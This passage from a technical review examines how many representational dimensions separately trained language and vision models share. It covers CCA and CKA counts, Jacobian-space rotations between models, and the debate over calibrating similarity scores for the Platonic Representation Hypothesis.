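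The count is a sum of correlations, none of which can exceed 1, so a count of 365 requires at least 365 correlated directions. Two typical language models in this set therefore share, at least partly, several hundred directions over photograph captions. Chance agreement can't explain this, because the scores come from held-out inputs. However, the photograph–caption pairs were split at random, so the figures would be somewhat too high if two captions of the same photograph were divided between the fitting and held-out sets. The language models also learned from overlapping web text, which may account for some of the agreement.

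The study also splits the aligned space into a shared and a private part. After rotating all the models to a common space with generalised Procrustes analysis, the researchers averaged the cross-covariance across every pair and computed the eigenvectors of the average. Since the data are whitened, each eigenvalue is roughly the average correlation between models along that direction. The r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the "consensus" subspace, and the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues span the private subspace.

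The researchers set r themselves and varied r/d from 0 to 1. The consensus part was more similar between models than the private part with the same number of dimensions, and a linear classifier recognised ImageNet classes more accurately from it. This shows that the ordering of directions is meaningful, but it doesn't locate a boundary between shared and private directions. The two subspaces overlap when r is above d/2, and both are the whole space when r = d. Comparing the eigenvalues with those from shuffled inputs would give an estimate of r, at least for the chosen d.

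The amount shared also depends on what each row of the table represents. When the researchers averaged the representations of the members of each concept, such as *dog*, the score for two language models rose from 0.73 to 0.91. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found a similar effect between vision and language models. They predicted one model's activations from the other's by ridge regression on 1,000 photographs and measured the average correlation over units. Averaging a language model's activations over several captions of the same photograph raised this correlation steadily, up to about ten captions when predicting language from vision. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. Averaging probably removes details of wording that a vision model cannot predict, so a count based on single captions can differ from one based on averages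 for the same models.

These results also conflict with *Ventriloquist LLMs*, in which Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment fails almost entirely in early and middle layers and appears only in the last one or two. In the displacement study, two language models were similar over a broad range of layers, especially the middle and deep ones. The studies may disagree because their tests differ. Middle-layer activations could match well between models and still be unsuitable for an output layer that normally takes the last layer's activations. It is too early to conclude that language models share a subspace only near the output.

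### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models could represent the same things but use them differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared the directions through which models act on their outputs. For each word, they computed the vector at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later. This takes two steps:

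1. Compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at the chosen layer alter the final layer, and average it over many positions and texts.
2. Multiply its transpose by the weights with which the output layer scores the word.

The result is a table with one row per word instead of one per input. Any dimension computed from this table describes how a model influences its output, so it may differ from the dimension of the activations.

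The debiased CKA between these tables averaged 0.78 in late layers across 23 language models from five families and 1,456 words. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Part of this agreement comes from the output weights, which gave a CKA of 0.64 on their own.

Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between the tables of two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They added each test word's rotated vector to the second model's activations and measured how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. At middle depth, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those caused by the second model's own vector for that word, compared with 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map. In late layers, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.78, so the rotation reached about 92% of the linear map's correlation.

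An exact rotation would preserve all three kinds of dimension, but the match is only approximate. When the researchers also rescaled the directions using each model's own covariance matrix, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost the same as for the linear map. The directions therefore seem to match better across language models than the amount of variance along each one. A count from CCA could be nearly the same in two models whose participation ratios differ.

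Their paper gives no estimate of a shared dimension. The rank of each rotation is at most the width of the narrower model, or the number of fitting words minus one if that is smaller. In one experiment they did reduce the rank. They rotated vectors from four language models into the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. This encoder has 1,024 units, and they fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, so its rank could not exceed 1,024. They then added, for example, the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to the encoder's activations for a photograph of a dog:

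| Map into the vision encoder | Share of tests in which the model named the new object |
|---|---|
| Full-rank rotation | 87% |
| Rotation limited to rank 300 | 74% |
| Rotation of GloVe word vectors, which have 300 dimensions | 51% |

Directions beyond the leading 300 evidently help, but neither 300 nor 1,024 is an estimate of how many dimensions the models share. The test used 24 pairs drawn from 12 kinds of object, and the differences between 12 vectors span at most 11 dimensions, so an 11-dimensional map designed for these objects could in principle do as well as the full rotation. A higher rank helps because the rotation is computed from other words and has to cover the directions needed for the test objects without being designed for them.

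Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, which could have created the agreement. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted each rotation on fewer than 600 class names, which limited its rank to less than 600. A rotated vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and the best linear map reached only 27%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. Much of what these classifiers share with language models may therefore be broad categories, which could need far fewer dimensions than individual classes.

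### The dispute over calibrated similarity

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a common representation as they become more capable. Their main evidence was that the nearest neighbours of an input in a language model overlap more with those in a vision model when the language model is larger. If global scores such as CKA also rose with model size, larger networks might share more of their representations.

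Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the greater width and depth of larger models can each raise a similarity score by chance. For unrelated representations that vary equally in all d directions, CKA is roughly d/n for n inputs, so wider layers appear more similar. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the maximum. Two models with 24 and 32 layers produce 768 scores, and deeper models produce more, which makes a high maximum more likely.

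Their calibration corrects for both. They take the maximum score over all pairs of layers, then repeatedly shuffle one model's inputs and find the maximum again. They use a high percentile of the shuffled maxima as the threshold. They then rescale the real maximum as Mahner and colleagues rescaled their scores, so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

After calibration, global scores largely stopped growing with model size. Agreement on nearest neighbours remained, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

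Shi and colleagues reply that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA rises with the participation ratios, so the layers with the highest effective dimension set the threshold, even though the observed maximum may come from other layers.

Suppose a vision model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 with a small language model and 0.33 with a large one. The vision model's participation ratio is 100, and the highest ratio in any layer is 100 in the small language model and 400 in the large one. With 1,001 inputs, the highest chance levels are 0.1 for the small model and 0.2 for the large one. If the thresholds equal these levels, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.16, so the large model now scores lower than the small one.

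To test this, Shi and colleagues compared 17 vision transformers with four families of language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs for the main comparisons. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
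| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The thresholds followed the highest chance level in all four families. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 per doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained after calibration. In the other three families, the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by 0.06 or less. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or final layer in advance, the trend of calibrated CKA kept its sign in every family.

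The LLaMA-1 reversal is statistically weak because the family has only three model sizes. These can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend across them can have a p-value below 1/6. The explanation for the reversal is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues expected the trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. Even with a fixed layer, the result can depend on preprocessing. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, the trend was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had, and −1.00 when they only scaled each representation to unit length.

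Gröger and colleagues are right that a rise in uncalibrated CKA is not evidence of a growing shared subspace. Shi and colleagues have good evidence that the trend's disappearance after calibration is not evidence against one. The results support only their conclusion that global convergence remains an open question.

The ENSD depends on the participation ratios as well as on CKA, so even a well-established trend in CKA would not determine how the number of shared dimensions changes. That number could grow while CKA stays flat, or shrink while CKA rises.

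Agreement on neighbours is even weaker evidence about the number of linear directions. Points on a flat ring have the same nearest neighbours as points on the earlier closed curve with three equal frequencies, if the neighbourhoods are small. Yet the ring has rank 2, the curve has rank 6, and their CKA is only 0.58. The Aristotelian hypothesis could therefore be entirely correct whether networks share few linear directions or thousands.

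### Looking for a stable number

None of the studies described here gives an estimate of the dimension shared by separately trained language models that stays the same when the sample size, the cut-off and the penalty all change. No other published study appears to give one either, though such an estimate may exist under another name.

A statistically significant overlap between models would not be enough to establish that they share directions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of models from different families, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words. The paper warns that this shuffled baseline is too easy to beat, because models with similar output distributions also have displacements of similar size, and shuffling destroys that similarity too. A baseline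 that preserves the sizes accounts for about 91% of the overlap, leaving roughly 0.06.

The remainder is largest in the leading directions. On one set of templated inputs, it averaged 0.080 in the first five directions and 0.013 beyond the ninetieth. The decline is gradual, so there is no reason to stop at six. A researcher could report six, ninety, or more directions, depending on how small a remainder they count as sharing.

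The displacement study is the best starting point for a better estimate, because it already varied the number of components and tested the maps on new inputs. A follow-up could raise d from 500 towards the width of the narrowest language model, increase the number of captions in proportion, and repeat the sweep with several penalties in place of plain whitening. A null that preserves the size of displacements would show how much of the agreement goes beyond similar outputs. If the count levelled off at the same value with 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 inputs and across a wide range of penalties, it would be the first good candidate for a dimension that is a property of the models.
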